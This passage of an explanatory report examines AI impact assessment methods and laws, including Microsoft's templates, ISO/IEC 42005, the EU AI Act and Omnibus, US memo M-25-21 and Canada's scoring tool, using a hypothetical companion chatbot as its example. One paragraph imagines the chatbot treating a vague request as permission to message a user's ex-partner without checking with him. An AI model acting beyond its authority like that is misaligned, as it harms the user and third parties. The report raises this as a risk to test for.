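An early assessment that includes talking to the intended users can prevent a failed project. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert et al., 2026) describes a large private firm that built an AI tool for tagging business documents. According to one of the project's leaders, the business was eager to show that it was doing something with AI. The firm hadn't adequately consulted the employees who would use the tool, and a designer described the result as "building something that no one was asking for". Employees received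 the tool poorly in testing, and the firm never deployed it.

The chatbot's makers should ask at this stage whether lonely adults need a chatbot at all. Given the results of the UBC trial, an app that introduces lonely people to each other is a serious alternative.

At the roadmap stage, the team considers the planned features together, because a combination can cause harm that no single feature would. Memory makes the chatbot seem attentive, evening notifications bring users back to it, and a monthly fee gives the company a reason to encourage both. If the team reviewed the three separately, it might find nothing alarming, even though together they make dependence more likely. When the designers start on one feature, they can list its effects in a short consequence scanning session.

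### How a harm becomes a work item

Harms identified in a workshop lead to product changes only when someone is assigned to address them. Microsoft's *RAI Assessment Template* (RAI stands for responsible AI) shows how to add harms to a software team's backlog, the ranked list of work still to do. The team numbers each threat and estimates its likelihood and impact. It then links the threat to a control that prevents, detects or responds to it, and records whether anyone has tested that control. The remaining work becomes a backlog item with a priority, concrete steps and acceptance criteria, which are the checks the work must pass before it counts as done.

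The backlog item has no field for an owner, and an unfinished item doesn't block a release. The chatbot's makers would need to add both:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Harm | The crisis detector misses messages in slang |
| Who it falls on | Users in crisis and their families |
| Work | Add slang to the training examples and ask two clinicians to check the labels |
| Owner | Lead developer |
| Test | 500 crisis messages in slang that the detector has never seen |
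| Release condition | No more than four misses |
| Who can waive the condition | The outside reviewer, in writing |
| After release | The support manager looks for missed messages in a monthly sample |

The limit is four misses in 500 because the makers want a miss rate below 2%. Ten misses would be exactly 2%, but a somewhat worse detector could get the same result by luck. A detector with a true miss rate of 2% would make four or fewer misses, and so pass, only about 3% of the time.

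A release condition should measure the harm itself, because a developer can complete the planned safeguards without reducing it. For example, users may become just as dependent on an app after the developer adds usage limits. Dependence takes months to develop, so the developer can't test for it before launch. It could release the app to 1,000 users first and admit more only if, after three months, fewer than 5% of them spend over three hours a day in the app.

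Microsoft's template has weaknesses that a team should correct before using it. Its seven threat categories mostly cover attacks and technical faults, such as data poisoning and privacy leaks. Dependence fits none of them, so a team relying on the categories could easily leave it out. The template's risk grid also gives a rare but critical harm the same "medium" rating as a very likely but minor one.

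Its approval score is more worrying. The team rates five aspects of the assessment from 1 to 5, and a total of 20 or more counts as "approved". An assessment rated 1 for its controls and 5 for everything else would total 21, so a team could describe a serious danger perfectly, have almost no protection against it, and still get approval. The chatbot's makers should treat a low rating for controls as a reason to stop, whatever the total.

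### Reviews before release

Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) describes a review process in which employees answer a few factual questions about a product, and their answers determine which requirements apply. A specialist team reviews "Sensitive Uses", in which foreseeable use or misuse could seriously affect someone's legal status or life opportunities, injure them physically or psychologically, or restrict their human rights. A companion chatbot would qualify because of the risk of psychological injury.

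It would also come under Microsoft's new policy on sensitive interactions, which requires techniques to prevent humanlike behaviour and boundaries that help users avoid "emotional entanglement". A chatbot sold as a companion might have to change its basic idea to comply. A product team would want to learn this at the concept stage, not in a review shortly before launch.

From July 2025 to June 2026, Microsoft reviewed nearly 2,500 generative AI products and features and more than 450 Sensitive Uses. It doesn't report how many the reviewers rejected, and the products in its case studies all went ahead. The numbers therefore don't show whether its reviewers can stop a product that managers want to release.

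In the case studies, teams changed their products. Before releasing an image generator, one team found that prompts such as "people jumping on a trampoline" could produce pictures of children even though the user hadn't asked for them. It made the safety filter more sensitive and accepted some extra false alarms. The team behind Copilot Health, which answers medical questions, worried that users would leave out important details, such as a recent long-haul flight when asking about a sore calf, so the team designed it to ask follow-up questions. More than 250 clinicians helped evaluate the product.

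Microsoft first released Copilot Health only to selected American adults, because its earlier research had involved the same demographic group. The chatbot's makers could likewise release it first to the kinds of people they tested it on. If they have tested it only on working adults in their thirties, they have little evidence about how it would affect a student or a retired bus driver.

### Changes that reopen the assessment

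The second version of Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard, the company's internal rules for AI, required teams to update an impact assessment at least once a year, whenever they added an intended use, and before each new release stage. These triggers would miss some important changes to the chatbot. If it runs on another company's model, the supplier might replace that model when no new use or release stage is due. The separate crisis detector would work as before, but the new model might reply worse to messages the detector misses.

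A practical rule is to rerun the tests after any change to the model, its instructions or the guardrails. The team would reopen the written assessment if a test failed, if new evidence emerged, or if the change affected one of the five components that define a use: purpose, capability, domain, deployer and subject. Doing a full assessment after every small change would take so long that developers would be tempted to call every change minor.

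| Change | What the team does again |
|---|---|
| The supplier replaces the model | All tests, including long conversations with every guardrail switched on |
| A university offers the chatbot to students | Baseline, estimates and severe-harm caps for students |
| The chatbot gains the ability to send messages | The full assessment, including effects on people who receive the messages |
| The company loosens the usage limits | Estimates of dependence and of relief from loneliness |
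| Badly handled crises exceed the high estimate | Estimates, weighing and the decision to keep the chatbot available |

Microsoft put Copilot Cowork, an agent that can send emails and schedule meetings, through a Sensitive Use review partly because it can act for users. Cowork needs the user's approval before it sends or changes anything, unless the user gave permission in the original instructions. This exception would be risky for the chatbot user who misses his ex-partner. If the chatbot treated "help me get her back" as permission, it could write to her without checking with him first, so the makers would need to test how it interprets vague requests.

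The makers should also assess the effects of retiring the chatbot. Some users will have talked to it every night for years, and they will need notice and perhaps help finding companionship elsewhere. The makers must decide who can save or delete the conversations, preferably before the business runs short of money and someone offers to buy them.

### Microsoft's template and ISO/IEC 42005

Microsoft (2022) published the *Responsible AI Impact Assessment Template*, the form its own teams used. A team first describes the system. For each intended use, it then explains how the system would solve the problem and lists the people with a stake in it, along with the potential benefits and harms for each. It also rates how mature the technology is, how complex the task and setting are, and how much control people have. The options for human control range from staff who only respond to technical alerts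 to staff who must approve every output.

The team then describes predictable failures, including false alarms and misses, and how deliberate or accidental misuse could harm each group. It also lists "unsupported uses", which Microsoft defines in the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* as reasonably foreseeable uses that it did not design or evaluate the system for, or that it recommends customers avoid. The chatbot's makers could list emergencies as an unsupported use, but they would still have to record what happens to a user who writes to the chatbot during an emergency.

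In the final section, the team collects the harms in a table, matches them to the 17 goals of Microsoft's standard where it can, and adds initial ideas for mitigating them. The table has no columns for likelihood, severity or an owner, and it doesn't include the benefits from the earlier table. A team could therefore complete the form without comparing benefits with harms.

Reviewers must approve the assessment before development begins, which is good timing because changing course is still easy. The sign-off is weaker, because the minimum check is for the product manager to confirm that the form is complete. Product managers usually have a strong interest in delivering the product, and a form can be complete even if the product it describes is terrible.

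The form is now partly out of date. Microsoft still offers it on its *Tools and practices* page, and an accompanying guide contains prompts, team activities and a case study. Microsoft's *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* describes a workflow tool, introduced for the company's own teams, that brings the standard's requirements together. Microsoft has since rewritten the standard, with one chapter on developing AI and another on deploying other companies' AI applications. According to Microsoft, the deployment chapter requires teams to document the residual risk and their reasons for proceeding. The 2022 form had no field for either.

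ISO/IEC 42005 covers similar ground for organisations of any size. The table of contents that ISO makes public includes sensitive and restricted uses, geographical areas and languages, and the complexity of the deployment environment, all of which also appear in Microsoft's form. Clause 5 deals with the process, including timing, responsibilities, approval and monitoring. Clause 6 deals with the written record:

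| Clause | Subject | Approximate length |
|---|---|---|
| 6.8.2 | Benefits and harms | Three pages |
| 6.8.3 | System failures and reasonably foreseeable misuse | Under a page |
| 6.9 | Measures to address harms and benefits | Up to two pages |

The title of clause 6.9 suggests that a team should plan how to reduce the harms and also how to secure the benefits, which Microsoft's final table leaves out. But clause 5.9, on analysing the results, takes up less than a page. That leaves little room for guidance on the hardest step, deciding whether the benefits justify the harms.

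Annex A of ISO/IEC 42005 explains how to use the standard with ISO/IEC 42001, which covers the policies, responsibilities and regular reviews an organisation uses to govern its AI (its AI management system). ISO describes the two standards as complementary, with ISO/IEC 42005 focusing on the effects on people and society. The chatbot's makers would use the management system to decide who can delay a launch, and the impact assessment would help that person decide whether to delay it.

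Only the standard's contents list, its foreword and the start of its introduction are free. The full 39-page document, which includes the text of the clauses, such as those on setting thresholds, and an example template in Annex E, costs 181 Swiss francs. The company could easily afford that, but few of its users would pay to find out what the standard recommends, so they would struggle to judge a claim that the company had followed it.

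### A one-page card or a full report

A thorough assessment is little use if decision-makers can't find the important parts. Bogucka and colleagues therefore designed a one-page impact assessment card. They held focus groups with five AI developers, three compliance experts and four members of the public, who said what they needed and sketched their own cards. The final card shows which groups receive each benefit and which groups each risk affects after mitigation. It also covers the system's data and accuracy and explains how to report a problem.

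They then compared the card with a longer report containing the same kinds of information. The 235 participants each wrote two emails for or against an AI system, one using a card and the other a report. One email was about a supermarket checkout that recognises faces, and the other about cameras that read number plates in the supermarket's car park. Two of the researchers scored the emails from 1 to 5 without knowing which document the writer had used.

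| Participants | Quality with report | Quality with card | Time with report | Time with card | Preferred the card |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 developers | 2.17 | 3.53 | 7 min 40 s | 6 min 5 s | 58% |
| 65 compliance experts | 2.31 | 3.59 | 9 min 55 s | 7 min 24 s | 58% |
| 105 members of the public | 1.91 | 2.92 | 6 min 34 s | 5 min 26 s | 70% |

Overall, emails scored an average of 3.33 with the card and 2.12 with the report, and the average time to read and write was 17% to 25% shorter with the card. Members of the public with a card outscored compliance experts with a report. Writers' self-rated expertise made no detectable difference.

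The scoring may have favoured the card. To get top marks, an email needed a clear recommendation and varied arguments on topics such as risks, data, benefits and mitigations, which are also the card's main sections, so a participant could do well by working through the card in order. The researchers scored how well people argued for a recommendation, not whether it was a good one, so the study doesn't show that cards lead to better decisions. Some participants found the card too simple, and one developer worried that "there may be something missing in the big picture".

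Bogucka and colleagues don't recommend replacing full reports with cards. The chatbot's makers could give the founders a card and attach the full record for the reviewer. The card would at least put benefits and remaining risks on the same page. It should also identify the most uncertain estimate, because readers can mistake a guess for a finding when it is neatly presented.

### Third-party assurance

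The makers could also ask outsiders to check their work. Kim and colleagues developed a prototype for third-party assurance, in which independent specialists examine both how an organisation built an AI system and what resulted. They interview the people responsible for each stage and collect data, code and documents. They then grade the process and the outcomes separately on a four-level scale, from "lagging" to "industry-leading", and write a report with recommendations.

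One of the graded outcomes is whether the system's positive effects outweigh its negative ones. The top grade requires strong reason to believe they do, taking into account how the effects are distributed, how they change over time and which are unintended. It also requires the organisation to have a strong plan for reducing the negative effects. The lowest grade is for projects that went ahead despite strong evidence that the benefits did not outweigh the harms.

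This goes further than Microsoft's form, but it leaves the weighing to the assessor. The grades also don't cover the case where nobody has evidence either way about the chatbot's net effect. The lowest grade requires strong evidence against the chatbot, and the next requires some reason to think the benefits are larger. Many new products will fall between the two. All the subcategories also count equally, so the balance of benefits and harms counts no more than, say, documentation.

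Kim and colleagues tried the prototype on the document-tagging tool and on a public agency's system for allocating housing assistance, interviewing 11 people across the two. They found problems, including a user of the housing system who wanted concrete information about its effects and had no way to get it. But they interviewed nobody who needed housing and didn't collect data on either system's performance, so the pilots couldn't test whether an assessor can establish that benefits outweigh harms. They also interviewed six experts. Most thought the framework was sound, though one couldn't imagine any organisation they had worked with agreeing to third-party assurance.

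### Team exercises and independent review

Short exercises by the team have practical advantages over an outside review. The designers of the memory feature know exactly what it stores, and they can often change it the same week. They are also there when the team makes decisions, whereas outsiders have to reconstruct those decisions later. In the housing pilot, three successive teams had worked on the system, and one interviewee found it hard to recall work from long ago.

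The product team's pay and reputation may depend on the launch. A product manager who has promised a date has a reason to rate a risk as "medium" when it might be "high", and may do so without noticing. The team also lacks authority over some of the most important decisions, such as the choice of business model.

An outside reviewer has less to lose by objecting, but may be no more able to stop a release. *Impact Matters!* (Züger, State and Winter, 2026) proposes an audit that researchers, charities and public bodies can use to examine AI projects already in operation, particularly those that claim to do good. The auditors rate a project's effects on society, the environment and the economy, and present the results in a form that the public can debate. The results could embarrass an organisation into changing its system, but they come too late to prevent the first harms. Microsoft's reviewers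 examine products before release, but they work for the company that wants to release them.

Paying an outsider doesn't remove the conflict of interest either, because an assurance firm that hopes for another contract has a reason to be lenient. A similar concern applies to Kim and colleagues' research on assurance, which PwC, an accounting firm that sells assurance services, partly funded. That doesn't make their findings wrong, but it is a good reason for someone else to repeat the tests. Kim and colleagues say that a proper trial would randomise the use of their framework and follow the systems over time.

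Without such a trial, the best case for combining the two approaches is that they fail in different ways. The chatbot's team could run a short exercise for every feature and save outside review for irreversible harms, such as a death after a missed crisis message, and harms the company profits from, such as user dependence. Employees are least able to judge the second kind impartially.

Kim and colleagues suggest that if money is short, outside review may be most valuable at the concept stage. That makes sense for a product that may have no users, like the document-tagging tool. It suits the chatbot less well, because the chatbot's most serious risk depends on how well its crisis detector works, and nobody can measure that before the detector exists. The chatbot's makers could pay for one day of outside questions at the start and a longer review before launch.

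The reviewer also needs some power over the launch. The company could agree to pay the same fee whatever the verdict, provide access to test data and pilot users, and let the reviewer speak to the board directly. It could also require the reviewer's signature before launch. The founders might keep the right to overrule a refusal, but only if they signed a statement of their reasons and the company published it. They could still release a dangerous product, but there would be a public record of the reviewer's objection.

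## Assessments required by law and what they have produced

The makers of the companion chatbot have assessed it voluntarily, but some organisations must assess their systems. The EU's AI Act requires assessments of high-risk systems. A White House memorandum requires them for "high-impact" uses of AI by American federal agencies, and a Canadian directive requires them for software that helps federal officials make decisions about people.

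A companion app that adults use at home would probably fall outside all three. The AI Act's list of high-risk uses covers areas such as employment, education, policing and access to essential services, but not companionship. The European Commission reviewed the list in May 2026 and saw no need for immediate changes, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. The American and Canadian rules apply only to government.

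Suppose, though, that a public body adapts the chatbot to talk to people waiting for counselling and recommend whom a counsellor should see first. The software has hardly changed, but it now influences who gets care, so any of the three regimes could apply.

| | EU: providers | EU: deployers | US federal agencies | Canadian federal departments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who must assess** | Suppliers of high-risk systems | Public bodies, private firms that provide public services, some lenders and insurers | Agencies with high-impact uses of AI | Departments whose software makes or supports decisions about clients |
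| **Which effects count** | Risks to health, safety and fundamental rights | Risks of harm to the people affected | Benefits, costs, and effects on privacy and civil rights | Effects on rights, health, economic interests and ecosystems |
| **Are benefits weighed?** | Not required | Not required | The agency records them, and an official accepts the risk | The department records them, but they don't lower the score |
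| **What follows** | The provider reduces risks to an acceptable level | The deployer plans oversight and complaints | The agency meets minimum practices or stops the use | The score determines the guardrails |
| **Who checks** | National authorities | National authorities, which receive the results | A colleague outside the development team, and the White House budget office | Expert reviewers for all but the lowest level, and the public |

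### The AI Act's duty on providers

Article 9 of the Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to run a risk management process throughout the system's life. The text on the European Commission's *Article 9* page has four steps:

1. Identify and analyse the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights when people use the system as intended.
2. Estimate and evaluate the risks from intended use and from reasonably foreseeable misuse.
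3. Evaluate any other risks that appear in data collected after release.
4. Adopt measures against the risks.

The provider must first eliminate or reduce risks through design, as far as technically feasible. It must then add controls for the risks it can't eliminate, and give deployers information and, where appropriate, training. For example, if the waiting-list version ranked students too low because they wrote only a few words, the company would have to try to fix the ranking before relying on a warning in the manual. It would also have to test the system before release against measures and thresholds set in advance, and consider whether the system was likely to harm people under 18 or other vulnerable groups.

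Step 4 refers only to the risks from step 1, which concern intended use, and someone could read it as making protection against misuse optional. But a later paragraph requires providers to reduce the risks identified and evaluated throughout the process, so a careful provider would also cover misuse.

Once the measures are in place, the residual risk from each hazard and from the system as a whole must be "judged to be acceptable". Article 9 doesn't define "acceptable" or mention benefits. It calls for "an appropriate balance" between the protective measures, not between benefits and harms. A provider could argue that a risk is acceptable because the system helps many people, but it doesn't have to make that argument or support it with figures.

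Article 9 also covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information. Suppose a university decides that it needs fewer counsellors because the software manages its waiting list so smoothly. The company could plausibly leave that effect out of its assessment, although it might harm students more than any error in the ranking.

### The AI Act's duty on deployers

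Some deployers must carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before they first use a high-risk system. The duty applies to public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and companies that use AI to judge people's creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. It doesn't cover AI in critical infrastructure. The European Commission's *Article 27* page lists six required elements, which a public university might complete like this:

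| Required element | Entry for the waiting-list version |
|---|---|
| The process in which the deployer will use the system | The counselling office consults the ranking when it assigns appointments |
| Period and frequency of use | Every weekday during term |
| People and groups likely to be affected | Students on the list, including those who write in a second language |
| Specific risks of harm to them | A student in danger is ranked low and waits for weeks |
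| Human oversight | A counsellor reads the messages behind each ranking |
| Measures if the risks materialise | Students can ask for a new review, and the office suspends the ranking after a serious error |

The university doesn't have to say what good the ranking will do or whether it considered hiring another counsellor. It must send the assessment's results to the national market surveillance authority, which polices products under the Act, but Article 27 doesn't require it to wait for approval. In similar cases it can rely on an earlier assessment, including one by the provider. That saves work, but an assessment from a university with few foreign students could miss the problem of second-language writers.

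The Act requires the Commission's AI Office to produce a template for this assessment. Campaigners still described the template as forthcoming in June 2026, and it doesn't appear to have been published since. In the meantime, deployers can find unofficial help. *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act* (Mantelero, 2024) sets out key elements for a model template. *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI* (Mantelero, 2026) provides a fuller method, with one questionnaire for researchers, another for the people who review their projects, and a worked case study.

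The 2026 note is for applicants to EU research programmes and covers planning, identifying risks, analysing and managing them, and involving affected people. In an example close to the companion chatbot, it warns that educational companion robots may suggest values to children, which could affect their freedom of thought. Mantelero aligned the method with the AI Act, but the note states that it isn't official EU guidance. A university that followed the method would produce a more thorough assessment than the six elements require, but couldn't be sure that an authority would accept it.

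### Why the EU postponed these duties

Neither duty applies yet. Both were due to start on 2 August 2026 for the uses on the high-risk list, such as employment and education. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the AI Omnibus, moved that date to 2 December 2027. For AI in products already covered by EU safety rules, such as medical devices and toys, it moved the start of the high-risk rules from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. There are therefore no results yet from compulsory assessments under the Act.

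The Commission proposed the Omnibus in November 2025 to reduce administrative burdens and give companies more time. According to the adopted text, compliance was costing more than expected because the technical standards and the national authorities were not ready on time. The Future of Privacy Forum found that only five countries had notified the Commission of a final contact point for supervision by the time the Omnibus was published, although the deadline was August 2025.

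EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint position by a European network of digital rights groups and organisations such as Amnesty International, says the law rolls back safeguards before they apply. EDRi argues that the Commission should have dealt with the delays through timely guidance and better-funded authorities. It also criticises the Commission for relying on discussions with industry without a robust impact assessment of its proposal.

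The Omnibus reduces protection during the delay, although it is supposed to leave the level of protection unchanged. A student whom a system ranks wrongly in 2027 has fewer safeguards than under the original timetable. But if the duties had started on time, many providers would have had to guess what counted as compliance, and many countries would have had nobody ready to check. The Future of Privacy Forum describes the changes as targeted and notes that the Act's core obligations remain.

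EDRi's objection to the grace period is stronger. A system already on the market when the rules start is exempt unless its design changes significantly. The Omnibus clarifies that one unit is enough, so a company that sells a single copy of a model before December 2027 can go on selling identical copies afterwards without meeting the new requirements. EDRi warns that this encourages companies to release systems early. The incentive is probably weaker for chatbots than for software inside a machine, because chatbot companies change their models often, but much will depend on which updates count as significant. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless, so the grace period would end for the university's software but might never end for a private clinic's.

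The Omnibus also lets deployers copy or cite relevant parts of a data protection impact assessment, which EU privacy law already requires for some uses of personal data. This avoids duplication, but EDRi fears that some deployers will use it to skip the rest, because most organisations' privacy assessments concentrate on data security. For the waiting-list version, a privacy assessment might explain thoroughly who can read the students' messages but never consider whether the system unfairly makes students who write very little wait longer.

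### What American agencies must assess

American federal agencies already have to carry out assessments. The Office of Management and Budget's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), also known as memorandum M-25-21, applies to "high-impact" AI. A use is high-impact if the AI's output is "a principal basis" for a decision or action with a significant effect on matters such as civil rights, access to government services, or health and safety. The memo lists 15 categories that agencies must presume to be high-impact, including assessing patients' risk in healthcare. If a veterans' clinic used the waiting-list version, that use would therefore be presumed high-impact.

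*Who Governs Government AI?* (Langevin, 2026) describes REACH VET, a Department of Veterans Affairs programme that uses predictive models to identify veterans at high risk of suicide so that clinicians can contact them. If the models miss a veteran in danger, that person may get no call, and wrong flags lead clinicians to spend time on veterans who don't need help.

The memo requires an impact assessment before an agency deploys a high-impact use. It must cover:

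- the intended purpose and expected benefit, compared with the agency's existing process
- the quality of the data and whether the model suits the task
- potential effects on privacy, civil rights and civil liberties, with planned mitigations
- when and how the agency will repeat the assessment
- direct costs and any expected savings
- comments from an independent reviewer within the agency who did not help develop the system
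- the signature of the official who accepts the risk

The memo comes much closer to weighing than the AI Act does. It uses the existing process as a baseline for comparison and calls for agencies to document the potential impacts of *not* using AI. A veterans' clinic would have to compare the software's ranking with the way its staff rank patients now, which might be little more than first come, first served. But the memo gives no rule for deciding when the benefits are large enough. The official who signs makes that judgement, and may belong to the office that wants the system.

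Langevin compares M-25-21 with M-24-10, the Biden administration's version, and describes a move from precaution towards weighing benefits against risks. M-24-10 required agencies to reduce unfair effects in advance, notify the people affected and let them opt out. M-25-21 relies more on appeals after a decision. A veteran can appeal only if they know that software put them low on the list, so removing the notice requirement also makes appeals less useful.

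Agencies must also test each high-impact use before deployment, monitor it, train its operators and provide human oversight. They must stop any use that doesn't meet the minimum practices. But the agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement in writing if meeting it would increase overall risk or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer must certify each waiver annually, report it to the budget office within 30 days and publish a summary.

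Small, temporary pilots are exempt if the chief AI officer certifies them, although they should still follow the practices where practicable. The exemption makes sense for learning about a system, but veterans in a pilot can suffer the same harms as anyone else. Under the memo, participants should be able to opt out, but only "when possible".

### What happened after the deadline

Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to put the practices in place. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* reports on an inquiry to 28 agencies that month.

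| Agency | Result in April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | Completed nine compliance fields for each of 90 deployed high-impact uses, and moved four others out of deployment |
| Labor | Listed one high-impact use, a tool that removes personal information from text, and reported full compliance |
| NASA | Said its one high-impact use had proper guardrails, but its inventory showed no completed independent review |
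| State | Retired one high-impact use, and gave no information about an appeal process for the other two |
| Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) | Reclassified a records system as not high-impact, and had not met all the requirements for its one deployed high-impact use |
| Energy | Reclassified both of its deployed high-impact uses as not high-impact |
| Commerce, Health and Human Services, Homeland Security, Justice, Transportation | Published no updated inventory and did not respond |

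Veterans Affairs produced the largest set of results. Its 90 uses include AI that helps to review colonoscopies and breast exams, where a missed cancer could be fatal. But a completed field doesn't show that the answer was right or that anyone improved the system because of it. The four withdrawals are better evidence that the deadline had some effect. The department retired those uses or returned them to an earlier stage, which exempted them from the requirements. FedScoop doesn't report whether the department had found a danger in them or had not finished the paperwork.

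NASA's case shows why the public inventories are useful. A spokesperson said the guardrails were in place, but the inventory listed monitoring procedures as still in progress. Without the inventory, outsiders would have had only the spokesperson's statement.

The missing information from Homeland Security is more serious than a small agency's late form because the department's high-impact uses include Mobile Fortify, an app officers use to photograph someone and check their identity against a database. A wrong match could have grave consequences for that person. The department had been in a partial shutdown for more than 50 days, but an expert at the Center for Democracy & Technology told FedScoop that agencies had been working on similar requirements since March 2024.

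Compliance was also poor before the current memo. Langevin cites a 2023 study that could verify fewer than 40% of the actions required under key federal AI policies. She expects small agencies to struggle most. One small agency, which supervises offenders in Washington, was still developing its procedures when it published its compliance plan.

M-25-21's only deadline for stopping non-compliant uses passed without any public account from five large departments. The budget office can demand records, but the memo creates no rights for the public, so a veteran couldn't use it to force an agency to assess a system.

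### How Canada turns answers into guardrails

Canadian departments complete a questionnaire called the Algorithmic Impact Assessment at the start of a system's design and again before they put it into use. They must publish the final result. According to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, the requirement covers systems that support a decision at any point, even if an officer makes the final decision.

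The version described in the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, dated May 2026, has 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation. The answers to the risk questions add up to a "raw impact score" of at most 169 points. Suppose that a federal department uses the waiting-list version to decide which veterans see a counsellor first, and gets these invented scores:

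| Risk area | Questions | Maximum score | Department's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 | 12 |
| System | 9 | 17 | 9 |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 | 9 |
| Decision | 1 | 8 | 6 |
| Impact | 20 | 52 | 31 |
| Data | 16 | 55 | 28 |
| **Total** | **65** | **169** | **95** |

The raw score is 95 ÷ 169, or 56%, which puts the system at Level III, "high impact". The department can also earn up to 77 points for mitigation. It deducts 15% from the raw score if it earns at least 80% of those points, and otherwise nothing.

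With 61 points, the department has 79% of the available mitigation points and the system stays at Level III. One more point raises that to 80.5%, which reduces the score by 15%, from 95 to 80.75. That is 48% of the maximum, so the system drops to Level II, "moderate impact".

One more point for mitigation can therefore remove several guardrails. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* links each level to a set of requirements. The table combines the current score ranges with some of the requirements from the version of the directive that applied until June 2025:

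| Level | Score | Peer review | Staff training | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0–25% | None | None | None |
| II | 26–50% | Required | Written documentation | None |
| III | 51–75% | Required | Documentation and courses | The department's deputy head |
| IV | 76–100% | Required | Documentation, recurring courses and proof of completion | Treasury Board |

A system could decide without direct human involvement at the lower levels, but a person had to make the final decision at the higher ones. Canada amended the directive in June 2025 to strengthen testing, transparency and the accountability of senior officials, according to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*, so some details may have changed.

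The credit for mitigation changes a system's level only if its raw score is near a boundary between levels. A system can drop from Level III to Level II if its raw score is below about 59%, and from Level IV to Level III if it is below about 88%. A system with the maximum raw score stays at Level IV even after the deduction. The rule therefore stops departments from using good paperwork to make a very risky system look harmless. But it gives them no credit for raising mitigation from 20% to 79%, and no extra credit for going beyond 80%.

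Consultation is worth 10 of the 77 mitigation points. The department could talk to no veterans and still earn the full deduction through the other questions, which are worth 67 points, or 87% of the total.

A more serious weakness of the risk score is that a grave effect on people can't produce a high level by itself. Questions about data are worth up to 55 points, slightly more than those about the system's impact on people. If a system got the maximum for both impact and decision but nothing in the other areas, it would score 60 out of 169, or 36%, which is only Level II, even though the impact questions cover rights, health and whether anyone can reverse the decision. A real system would score something in the other areas too. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute explains that the Treasury Board sets each question's points by its significance relative to the others, so the weights are judgements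 rather than measurements of harm.

The instructions also tell departments to choose the lowest-scoring option if they don't know an answer. If the veterans' department knew less about its data and scored 11 points fewer as a result, its raw score would fall to 84, or 49.7%, and the system would drop to Level II without any mitigation credit. Gasiola and colleagues identified the same problem in recording a probability of zero for harms nobody has yet observed. A safer rule would assign the highest score until the department found the answer.

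Departments record the expected benefits to clients, but these don't reduce the score. The questionnaire determines how much protection a system needs, not whether the system is worth having. This avoids the temptation to excuse a risk with optimistic claims about benefits, but it also lets a useless system with a low score go ahead with few guardrails.

Publication lets outsiders see some of the results. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for a machine-learning system that helps organise employment insurance work show a raw score of 30 on an older version of the assessment tool. This put the system at Level I, so it needed no peer review or public notice. Peer reviewers must examine systems at Levels II to IV, according to the Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*. A department that scores its own system too low can therefore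 avoid the peer review that might have caught the error.

### Classifying a system out of the duty

All three regimes give organisations a reason to choose the lower category. An official who classifies a system as high-impact has to find a reviewer, arrange tests and sign for the risk, and can avoid most of that work by deciding that the system isn't high-impact. Many uses are close to the threshold, so an official can prefer the lower category without being dishonest.

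The Energy Department's reclassified uses at Oak Ridge National Laboratory were Microsoft's Copilot assistant for office software and Copilot Studio. The original label may well have been a mistake, because an assistant that drafts emails and summarises meetings is rarely a principal basis for a decision about anyone's rights. Under M-25-21, AI can be part of an important process without being high-impact. The EPA's records system could be a similar case.

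But a manager could also use Copilot to screen job applicants, and the memo presumes that AI used for employment decisions is high-impact. No single label would then fit the whole product. The department would do better to approve email and meeting notes as ordinary uses and require an assessment for hiring.

Removing harmless systems from the high-impact list can also improve the assessments of dangerous ones. Suppose an agency has 2,000 staff hours a year for assessments and ten dangerous uses to review. It can spend 200 hours on each, but only 40 if it also reviews 40 harmless office tools and divides the time equally. Reviewers are then more likely to miss a serious flaw.

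The EU used a similar argument when it narrowed the definition of a "safety component", which helps determine whether AI in a product is high-risk. The Omnibus explains that the old definition was unclear and could have covered systems that posed no real danger. AI used solely for purposes such as convenience or efficiency no longer counts, unless its failure would endanger health or safety. This exemption is sensible for software that picks a toy's next song, but harder to apply to a toy that talks to children about their worries. The manufacturer might call the conversation a convenience even if a bad reply could endanger a distressed child. EDRi expects some companies to exploit such ambiguity.

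The timing of a reclassification is weaker evidence of whether it was honest than a description of what the system does, whose decisions it influences and how often staff depart from its advice. A change made just before a deadline looks suspicious, but people may also have read the definition carefully for the first time because of the deadline. If the clinic's counsellors followed the software's ranking 98% of the time, the clinic's claim that the ranking was only advice would be hard to accept.

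M-25-21 requires agencies to publish a summary and justification when they decide that a use isn't high-impact even though it falls in a category presumed to be. This is harder to argue under Canada's broader rules, which cover even systems that only assist an officer.

The EU has moved towards less disclosure. A provider can classify a system in a listed high-risk area as not high-risk if it concludes that the system poses no significant risk of harm. The Commission proposed that these providers no longer register their systems in a public database. The final Omnibus kept the registration but, as EDRi points out, no longer requires the entry to include the provider's reasons. Providers must still document their reasoning and show it to national authorities on request. A student ranked last by the waiting-list version could find out that the company had exempted its software, but could not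 see the company's reasons in the database.

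## What assessment before release misses

Even a careful and honest assessment will miss some effects. In "The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action" (1936), the sociologist Robert K. Merton gave five reasons why actions have consequences that nobody expected. All five could affect the companion chatbot:

| Merton's cause | Example for the chatbot |
|---|---|
| **Ignorance:** people act without knowing everything relevant, often because finding out would take too long | Nobody has studied people who have talked to a companion chatbot every night for ten years |
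| **Error:** they misjudge the situation or rely on what worked before | The company adds voice calls but keeps its text-based crisis detector, which receives a transcript without the sobbing |
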